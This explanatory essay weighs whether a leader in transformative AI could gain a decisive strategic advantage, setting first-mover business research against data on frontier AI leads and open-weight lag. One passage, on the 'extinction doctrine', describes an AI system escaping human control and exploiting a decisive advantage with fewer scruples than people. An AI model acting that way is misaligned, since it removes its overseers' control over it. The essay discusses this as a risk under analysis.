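# Could transformative AI give its leader a decisive strategic advantage that first-mover evidence would not reveal?

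## What the claim says and what it is set against

The companies that build the most capable AI systems release new ones every few months, and the lead passes from one to another within weeks or months. Chinese developers' open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and adapt, trail the best American systems by roughly three to seven months, according to estimates in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026). In most industries, this pattern would suggest at best a modest first-mover advantage, a benefit from being early that may or may not last. Some researchers and officials expect AI to be an exception. They think the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI could gain lasting dominance over everyone else, even if it started only slightly ahead.

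The idea has reached policy in Washington. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that President Trump has since proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Neither statement makes clear what the winner would gain. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that talk of an AI race could for years mean either ordinary economic competition or a contest for control of the world's future, and that the second meaning became prominent only in 2024.

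Writers also differ on what the leader must build first. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can, but definitions vary. Rendall and colleagues require it to at least match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, whereas *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform. The boldest claims about dominance concern superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that changes the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. AGI could fall short of that if factories, armies and offices took decades to adopt it.

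### What would make an advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in chapter 5 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has such an advantage, in the wording Mateusz quotes, when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor can meet this definition without going on to dominate the world. Whether it meets the definition also depends on its surroundings. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice now.

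Bostrom's definition does not specify how long the advantage must last. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a newer definition, which requires that the holder can get the outcomes it wants in every domain of power and can keep that ability indefinitely. A state whose lead will lapse in two years has a decisive strategic advantage under Bostrom's definition if that is long enough to take control. Under the newer definition, it must also be able to stay in control afterwards, which it might do by shutting down its rivals' AI programmes while it still leads.

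Market leadership is far weaker than either. A firm with the best model and the most customers is still bound by laws it did not write, and competitors can hire away its staff. Military superiority comes closer, but a much stronger state can still fail to impose its will, and Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as examples. The same post describes an intermediate case in which AI makes the United States strong enough to win a war against all the BRICS countries (a bloc that includes China and Russia), though with sizable losses. The United States would then negotiate from a stronger position, but it would still have to negotiate. Being able to destroy the world is also not enough, because it does not give a state the power to rule it. Against a nuclear-armed opponent the requirement is stricter, since the leader must reduce the expected harm from retaliation below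 what Patell and Guest call unacceptably disastrous levels.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and can exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A singleton could therefore arise by agreement, without any actor ever having held a decisive strategic advantage, and an actor with such an advantage could decline to form a singleton. But an agency with a decisive technological lead could also form one by using that lead to stop others from catching up. Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, might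 be perpetually stable, which is how a temporary lead could have permanent results.

### Time lead, capability gap and relative power

People arguing about how far ahead a leader is often conflate three quantities. The time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at the same moment. Relative power is how far the leader can get its way against the follower, given everything else both have, such as armies, factories, allies and nuclear weapons.

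A capability gap can grow while the time lead stays constant. Suppose two cars leave the same traffic light ten seconds apart, and each gains one metre per second of speed every second. Twenty seconds after the first car sets off, it has covered 200 metres and the second car 50. Ten seconds later, the figures are 450 and 200. The second car still passes every lamp post ten seconds after the first, but the distance between them has grown from 150 metres to 250. If both cars settled at the same steady speed, the distance would stop growing, and if the road ended at a wall, the second car would pull up beside the first. Whether the second car is falling behind also depends on the measure, since its distance has risen from a quarter of the first car's to nearly a half.

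A lead measured in months is a poor guide to the capability gap unless one knows how fast both sides are moving, and a worse guide to relative power. The Cipher Brief calls the present American lead effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". Both judgements can be right. The Cipher Brief assumes the current pace of AI progress and military procurement. Aschenbrenner has in mind an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI so strongly that progress keeps speeding up and only a few months separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

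### The claim in four links

Put in full, the claim is a chain:

1. Some actor reaches the relevant level of AI ahead of the others.
2. Its lead grows, or at least lasts.
3. The lead converts into power over rivals.
4. The rivals cannot respond in time, whether by catching up, stealing the technology, forming a coalition, sabotaging the leader or threatening retaliation.

The claim depends on all four, so disproving any one would defeat it. Evidence from ordinary markets bears mostly on the first two, since it can show how often pioneers lose their lead and how quickly imitators arrive. It reveals little about the other two, because firms in a functioning market do not disarm one another and are usually subject to courts or regulators.

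The links also depend on one another, and speed affects them all. Very fast progress would widen the capability gap, bring new weapons sooner and leave rivals less time to react. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such fast changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the participants thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. The survey measured opinion, and the respondents were forecasting something that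 nobody has observed.

Amadori and colleagues call the view that accepts every step of this argument the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems eventually do most AI research, so the best systems build their successors fastest and any gap between leader and follower can only widen. The leader then uses its systems for weapons research until it can neutralise its opponents' defences cheaply and at little risk. Aschenbrenner gives the fullest version. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the technological edge of the American-led coalition over Iraq in 1991, and he thinks the advantage would probably extend to destroying an adversary's nuclear deterrent before it could be used. Yet he is unsure that the United States would keep its lead, because he expects China to steal the key algorithms and catch up unless American laboratories improve their security.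 *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes the strong form of the claim in its formal model by setting the second mover's payoff at approximately zero, so its results cannot count as evidence that second place is worthless.

Other writers dispute the second link in the chain. In an annual letter quoted at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the analyst Dan Wang argues that Chinese laboratories are well placed to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence, and that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. He makes an exception for an advantage that is immediately decisive. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, goes further and denies that AI has any single threshold that confers a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. Daniel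 Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) paraphrases and then answers an older version of this objection. In that version, AI development would resemble the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects, technology that spreads by trade and theft, and coalitions that form against whoever is in front. Coalitions belong to the fourth link, so this version does not rest on diffusion alone.

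People who study how organisations use technology doubt the third link. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues for *AI and International Security* (2026) that the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues more broadly that winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit without a theory of how to convert the lead into one. Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" go further. They expect AI to take over much human work, perhaps nearly all of it, without producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over the rest.

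Students of nuclear strategy can accept that the capability gap is large and growing and still reject the conclusion that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, describe nuclear deterrence as a key check on the ability of even technologically very powerful states to impose their preferences on weaker ones. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. On this view, a follower that can still retaliate does not need to catch up in AI. But Luisa Rodriguez concedes in her summary of the interview that a very fast burst of progress could leave adversaries too little time to adapt and open dangerous windows of vulnerability.

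Someone can also accept the chain in principle but reject it under present conditions. Mateusz separates a theoretical thesis, that some achievable AI technology would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, from a practical one, that the United States can gain that advantage in present circumstances and soon enough to justify the investment. He doubts the practical thesis, partly because nobody knows what conditions AI systems would need to improve themselves rapidly, or how far that improvement could go.

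### Who the leader might be

The weak points in the chain depend on who is in front. A firm is most likely to get there first, since the ability to develop new models lies mainly with the leading laboratories, as Adam Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power*. But a firm is badly placed for the later links. One participant in Grace's reading group quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize anyone else's. The participant who quoted the estimate thought it too demanding, because a project that could defeat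 the armies of the major powers would not need to out-produce their economies.

A state that already accounts for a quarter of world output would only need to triple its output to match everyone else combined, and it has an army and the legal power to commandeer what its companies build. In practice, a firm may hold the technical lead while its government turns that lead into power. Patell and Guest think this quite possible even if American AI companies stay independent, because the government can buy what it needs. It has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. They add that rival governments may assume close ties between company and state where few exist. For instance, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

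Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both want the leader to be a coalition of democracies. A coalition would start with more resources than any one member and have fewer rivals to overcome, but its members would have to agree on how to share the technology and when to use it. Its advocates mostly imagine it using its lead to bargain, by offering outsiders a share of the benefits if they accept its terms.

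The leader might also be an AI system that has escaped human control. Amadori and colleagues describe an "extinction doctrine" whose adherents largely agree with the dominance doctrine about the pace and extent of AI progress but deny that the winning state or firm would keep control of what it had built. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that it does not matter who wins the race. An AI would begin without territory, soldiers or legal standing, which makes the third link harder for it than for a state. But it might act on a narrower advantage than human leaders would. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's argument that many of the considerations that keep human leaders from exploiting a decisive strategic advantage would not apply to an artificial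 system. For example, a machine might not share people's reluctance to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

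## What research on first movers has found

In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants advised companies with a new kind of product to get to market first. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026) credits much of the later doubt about this advice to strategy scholar Marvin Lieberman and marketing scholar David Montgomery. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), they surveyed the research, found that researchers used the term inconsistently, and asked for proof that the advantages existed. The hundreds of studies since then mainly address whether an early leader keeps its lead, which is the second link in the argument for a decisive advantage. Most treat the first firm to sell a product in a new market as the first mover, so an inventor who never sells anything does not count.

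### Why being early can help or hurt

Lieberman and Montgomery traced first movers' advantages to technological leadership, the pre-emption of scarce assets, and switching costs. A technological leader gains experience before its rivals, so its costs fall sooner, and it may protect what it has learned through patents or secrecy. Scherer (2015) cites a survey in which 100 American companies reported that they would have developed all but about 14% of their inventions without patent protection. In many industries, a head start and accumulated experience protect an innovator better than a patent does.

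Pre-emption means taking the best sites, raw materials or suppliers before others can, or becoming the brand that customers think of first. Switching costs keep customers from leaving once they have trained staff on a product, bought software for it or joined a loyalty scheme. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more valuable the more people use it. None of these guarantees a lasting lead. In his encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* (2010), Lieberman judges that pre-empting resources is appealing in theory but seldom gives a firm a large advantage in practice.

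Followers have advantages too. They can free-ride on the pioneer's research and on its efforts to explain the product to customers, and they can wait until it is clear which design buyers want. New technology may also give them another way into the market. The pioneer may be slow to adapt, which Lieberman and Montgomery call incumbent inertia, because it has sunk money into old equipment or hesitates to launch a better product that would take sales from its existing one. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer with great success, then failed when personal computers arrived.

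A follower can also win by improving on the original. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), in *Late Mover Advantage*, give the example of freeze-dried coffee, where Nestlé's Taster's Choice overtook the pioneer, Maxim, after finding a better market position.

Competitors can often copy an innovation quickly and for less than the pioneer spent. Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a handbook chapter, reports studies by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of the pioneer's costs and did so within four years in 60% of cases. He also found that details of new products and processes tended to leak within a year of a product's introduction. Information leaks when staff change jobs, researchers publish, customers talk, and competitors take products apart. Another study in the chapter, of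 46 major product innovations, found that the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

### The pioneers missing from the data

Until the early 1990s, the statistics showed pioneers with larger market shares than later entrants. Most came from PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy), a database of companies' reports about their own businesses. In one PIMS sample of consumer goods, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, compared with 17% for early followers and 12% for late entrants. In another database, ASSESSOR, the second brand to enter a market won 71% as much share as the pioneer, and the third won 58% as much.

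*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) criticized both databases for covering only firms that had survived and for relying on a current employee to say when the firm had entered the market. More than half of the firms in PIMS described themselves as pioneers, including direct competitors in the same category. Their *First to Market, First to Fail?* (1996) repeated the criticism for managers and warned that the missing failures might change the statistics.

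The 1993 study used 450 articles and 125 books to reconstruct the history of 50 product categories, with about 500 brands. Wherever possible, it relied on accounts written while each market was forming, because later memories tend to favour the winners. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine *Financial World* praised Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising that ran the world's largest chain of highway restaurants. A reader today might guess that this description referred to McDonald's.

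Fourteen of the categories had too little information for the main statistics, which left 36. These came from three samples, two of which Golder and Tellis deliberately made favourable to pioneers. One drew on categories whose leading brands had barely changed since 1923, and the other on categories with famous pioneers such as Xerox and Polaroid. Golder and Tellis counted a pioneer as a failure if it stopped selling in the category under its original brand name. They also followed the early leaders, the firms with the largest market share when each category began to grow quickly.

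| | Self-described pioneers in PIMS | Pioneers in the historical study | Early leaders in the historical study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Failed firms not covered | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Share still leading their category | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for only five years. The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in the post-war categories. Golder and Tellis attributed the early leaders' success to their ability to spot an opportunity and willingness to commit large resources to it.

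The contrast with PIMS shows how survivor bias inflates estimates of pioneers' market share. Of the 36 pioneers, 17 had failed by the time of the study and so had no share. The other 19 had an average share of 19%, almost twice the 10% average for all 36. Survivor bias accounts for roughly half of the gap between the historical study and the earlier ones. Golder and Tellis attribute most of the rest to mistakes about who came first. For instance, one ASSESSOR study treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

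Golder and Tellis's results depend on how they defined each market. They counted Xerox as a late entrant to copiers, behind 3M's Thermofax. Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, objected that Xerox could equally count as the pioneer of plain-paper copying, since Thermofax machines needed coated paper. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that if researchers may define markets narrowly enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of something and no evidence could count against pioneer advantage.

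The 1998 article also reports Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon's meta-analysis of 90 tests for first-mover advantage from 22 studies. They identified four questionable research choices: measuring success by market share, selecting industries that favour pioneers, ignoring differences in firms' capabilities, and leaving out firms that failed. A test that combined all four had a 99% chance of finding a positive relationship between pioneering and performance, compared with 8% for a test that used none, but leaving out failed firms had no statistically significant effect of its own. This need not contradict Golder and Tellis, whose main result concerned the size of the advantage, because the meta-analysis recorded whether each test found one.

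Different measures of success can also give different results. In a 2003 study of PIMS data, William Boulding and Markus Christen found that pioneers earned higher profits than followers for about 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. The pioneers apparently kept their extra market share, but their higher long-term costs outweighed the gain.

Lieberman and Montgomery concluded in 1998 that early entry tends to raise market share, by an amount that varies greatly between products and countries. The advantage fades over time but is larger when competitors take longer to arrive. Price and advertising affect market share more than order of entry does. Lieberman and Montgomery saw little use in further studies of market share and asked for more work on profits and survival. Lieberman has since become more sceptical. He told UCLA Anderson Review that "on balance, first-movers don't do well",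 and he considers the problem of failed first movers missing from the data unsolved.

### When the pace of change matters

Because results vary so widely around the averages, later researchers have asked when early entry helps. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla, whose framework Lieberman and Montgomery present in their handbook chapter, sort markets by how fast the technology and the market change. Pioneers do best when technology changes slowly. With Scotch tape, both changed slowly, so its maker could keep its early position. With sewing machines, the technology changed slowly but the market changed quickly, and a pioneer could still keep its lead if it had the production and distribution to serve each new group of buyers.

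Fast technological change makes a lead much harder to keep. A rival has to imitate the pioneer if the product stays roughly the same, but can skip the pioneer's version and sell something better if the product is improving quickly. Under the framework, pioneers in digital cameras, where the technology moved faster than the market, had little prospect of a short-term or long-term advantage. Pioneers in personal computers, where both moved fast, could make some quick profits but had little prospect of a lasting advantage.

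The categories are loose, but some evidence supports the prediction. A 2016 study by Jaime Gomez, Lanzolla and Juan Maicas found that Europe's pioneers in second-generation mobile telephony lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Golder and Tellis found that 67% of pioneers of durable goods failed, compared with 28% of pioneers of non-durable goods, and they attributed the difference to faster technological change.

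AI combines rapid technical progress with a rapidly growing market, so the framework would predict frequent changes of leader. But some pioneers have stayed ahead through repeated changes in technology. Samsung became the leading maker of DRAM, a type of computer memory, and then brought out each new generation before its rivals. It could charge high prices until they caught up, and it used the profits to develop the next generation. A study of disk drives found that early entrants to a new generation gained an advantage only if they had strong technological capabilities.

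A study of 45 office products and consumer durables found that network effects shortened pioneers' survival overall but could lengthen it for large pioneers and for pioneers of more radical, technology-intensive products. Fast change is therefore most dangerous to a leader when someone else produces it.

### What these studies can and cannot observe

First-mover research measures a firm's market share, profit, or survival. It follows firms over years or decades, mostly in the United States, as they compete for customers who are free to buy elsewhere. The law also limits what a winner can do. Bell, for example, is one of the four pioneers in Golder and Tellis's study that still led their categories. It dominated the telephone business only after settling a patent dispute with Western Union, in which it agreed to pay Western Union 20% of its revenue for 17 years.

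None of these studies measures what would happen if a pioneer's product greatly accelerated the pioneer's own research. Weak versions of this feedback exist. Computer makers, for example, can use their machines to design better ones. MITS, which pioneered personal computers, still lost the market to IBM, but this is a poor test because IBM already had far more powerful computers of its own.

Samsung comes closer, though its feedback loop depended on money. Chip sales produced profits, which paid for engineering. A rival with another source of funds could pay for engineering too, and Samsung itself had needed a large injection of outside resources to get started. A company with an AI system that could do the work of researchers, however, might keep the best version for itself, and rivals could not then buy an equivalent at any price.

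The studies also include no winner that could coerce its rivals, so the conditions under which firms compete partly explain why the studies show no lasting domination.

### How much carries over to transformative AI

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, applied this literature to AI companies. They suggested that an early leader might secure scarce hardware, data and research talent, but acknowledged that AI might offer no first-mover advantage. AI development might instead be a perpetual race in which companies compete to stay ahead of one another. They also noted that extremely rapid progress would probably widen the gaps between companies, and cited economic research suggesting that perpetual races tend to produce one entrenched leader. Economic theory therefore does not always predict that rivals catch up.

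Golder and Tellis's median post-war pioneer led its market for five years. That is a short time in most industries, but a lead that long would outlast an intelligence explosion that finished within a year. The finding that market leads usually erode within years therefore can't rule out the claim that a lead of months in transformative AI would be decisive.

Followers could still imitate the leader, but this would limit only how many months or years they lag behind. A follower that could always learn and apply the leader's methods within a year would stay about a year behind, but the gap in capability could grow.

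Secrecy could also slow the leaks. If a company uses a system only for internal research, competitors cannot take it apart and there are no customers to describe it. Manufacturing processes, which firms use without selling, are a rough parallel, and Mansfield found that they tended to leak more slowly than products. Information could still get out through departing staff or theft, and a single stolen copy of a trained model might transfer much more than an engineer could remember.

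Followers could also still learn from the leader's mistakes, and merely knowing that an approach works can save a rival years of failed experiments. This helps most when the follower is already close. Lieberman and Montgomery stress that a fast follower must invest in its own research well before it enters, or it will be unable to recognise and use the pioneer's discoveries. A second leading laboratory or a well-funded state programme might meet that condition, but a country that had waited to see whether AI mattered would not. Incumbent inertia might help followers less than it did in the minicomputer industry, because a leader whose AI systems search for better methods has less reason to keep its old ones. But its managers could still choose the wrong approach, and a rival might find a different one that needed less computing power.

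It is also unclear which firms in the studies resemble a leader in transformative AI. The first company to sell an AI chatbot corresponds to Golder and Tellis's market pioneer. The actor that is ahead when AI begins to do most AI research might have more in common with their early leaders, which committed large resources as growth took off and still led in just over half of the categories. That comparison somewhat favors early leaders, because a firm counts as one only if it wins the early growth phase. Still, it shows that some later entrants held long leads even though pioneers' leads were short on average.

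Average outcomes for first movers matter less if a single lasting lead could be decisive. Golder and Tellis studied 50 product categories and could clearly attribute a pioneer's lasting leadership to early entry in only one, vegetable shortening, where the pioneer was Crisco. If the same odds applied to AI, most early leads would not last, but the rare exception would affect every other country and company. There is no strong reason to assume the same odds, though, because they come from products that did not speed up research.

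The first-mover evidence is most useful for a gradual transition, where progress is slow enough for followers to copy, learn and enter with something better. It becomes less useful as the leader's own AI systems account for more of the progress. All the advantages that Lieberman and Montgomery attribute to followers depend on the follower still being able to enter the market. If the leader could shut down a rival's data centres, the rival would gain nothing from the leader's work, even if it had learned everything it needed from it.

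## How long leads have lasted in the AI market

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compiles a capability ranking in which the median leading model has stayed on top for about seven weeks, compared with five years for Golder and Tellis's median post-war pioneer. The figures measure different things, since a company that loses first place can release a better model a month later and still have its customers. But the AI record is the most direct evidence available on whether leads in AI last, and most of it suggests that they erode quickly.

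### Who has led the ranking

Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index from benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score close to 100%, so the index combines more than 50 of them. Epoch assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

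Here C is the model's general capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the values together, so it can compare a model tested only on old, easy benchmarks with one tested only on hard ones, as long as other models have results on both kinds. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

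OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026. The longest lead among those 17 was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which is true of models but not of companies. Epoch AI also publishes a list of record-setting models with their developers, and in eight of the 17 cases OpenAI overtook itself. The other nine changes were between companies:

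| Company with the top model | Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to February 2024 | 12 months |
| Anthropic | February to April 2024 | 6 weeks |
| OpenAI | April to June 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | June to September 2024 | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | 6 months |
| Google | March to April 2025 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | 7 months |
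| Google | November to December 2025 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | 6 months |
| Anthropic | From June 2026 | Still first in early August |

OpenAI therefore held first place for about four-fifths of the time from when GPT-4 lost it until June 2026. This figure is more relevant here than the seven-week median, because a company keeps its lead when its new model overtakes its old one, and it shows a much stronger position. But OpenAI's longest unbroken lead after GPT-4 lasted only seven months, and two rivals have taken first place from it.

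Some of the changes of leader may be noise, because Epoch counts any increase in the top estimated score as a change. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, while the uncertainty range around each model's score spans more than six. Epoch says that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

### How far behind the followers are

Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose parameters are kept private. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no available model was significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, since an open-weight model counts as caught up if it beats the older model in 5% of simulated re-estimates of their index scores. If the open-weight model's central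 estimate must be higher, the lag rises to six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag was short in both periods but did not shrink.

These figures probably understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public benchmarks and private ones, which developers cannot easily train for. It concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also warned that some hosting services run open-weight models badly, which would make the models look worse than they are.

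The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and it warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than cyber.

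Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag of open-weight models overlaps with China's lag behind the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier had been American. The best-known case of catching up came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. R1 scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of the preview version of o1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, but three points behind the full o1, which was then five weeks old. Even so, many people concluded that China had drawn level. DeepSeek claimed a training cost of just $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American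 chips* recounts.

A similar debate followed the release of Kimi K3 by another Chinese company, Moonshot, in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 counted 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot had published results. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. It scored higher on Epoch's index than every model released before March 2026, which put it a little over four months behind the frontier. The gap was wider in some fields, including offensive cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on these tasks, although it was the best open-weight model they had tested.

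Estimates from the second half of 2026 differ on whether China is closing the AI gap with the United States. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6% (2026)*, from ChinaTechNews, reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the performance gap fell to 6% in June, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put it at around 3%. But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that China's lag might grow to nine months because the United States had tightened access to rented chips and American companies had made their models harder to copy.

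Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Tom's Hardware used the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on it, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28% less. The firm had recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models do worse. The engineer Sebastian Raschka instead uses an index whose tests stay fixed, to compare models over several years. On December 3 the same two models scored 368 and 337 on that index, a difference of 8%, according to HeadTopics' Japanese-language report *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

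Raschka's figures also depend on the day he measures. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By December 3, that closed model was 93 days old and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. A follower's measured lag is shortest on the day it releases a model. Most estimates still put the leading Chinese models months rather than years behind. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently placed them behind, even as commentators repeatedly said China was catching up.

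### How followers catch up

Knowledge leaks from AI laboratories much as it does from other firms. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes researchers gossiping, changing employers, and reconstructing a rival's methods from public information. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information. Several laboratories produced reasoning models after OpenAI had shown with o1 that the approach worked.

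Later developers also need less computing to reach a given level. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, yet R1 scored over 13 points higher on the index. Better methods explain much of this, and the follower did not develop all of them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, argues that China has produced some important efficiency gains but that American innovations far outnumber them.

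A newcomer with enough money can enter late and come close to the front, but money may not be enough to stay there. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 was within a point of the top score on Epoch AI's index. Epoch estimates, speculatively, that xAI used over seven times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later. A year after Grok 4, xAI's Grok 4.5 was more than eight points behind the leader.

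Followers can also train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. As CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes it, a developer sends one model many prompts, chosen to target particular skills, and uses the responses to train another. Companies routinely do this with their own models, for example to make smaller versions. Distillation becomes adversarial when a rival does it without permission. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic found more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which the company attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to ChinaTalk, a later campaign attributed to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering. These accusations come from a competitor, and several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation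 explains their progress.

ChinaTalk compares following the leader in AI to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind the rider in front. Besides distilling the leader's models, a follower can adopt methods that the leader has already paid to test. It can also wait a few months for the prices of specialised datasets and training tasks to fall, and spend the savings elsewhere.

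### Whether commercial leads have lasted

A technical lead gives little commercial protection if customers can soon get the same ability more cheaply. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that open models which can run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, so a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with any given level of capability. In AISI's simulated network attacks, a full-length run cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though that model was less capable.

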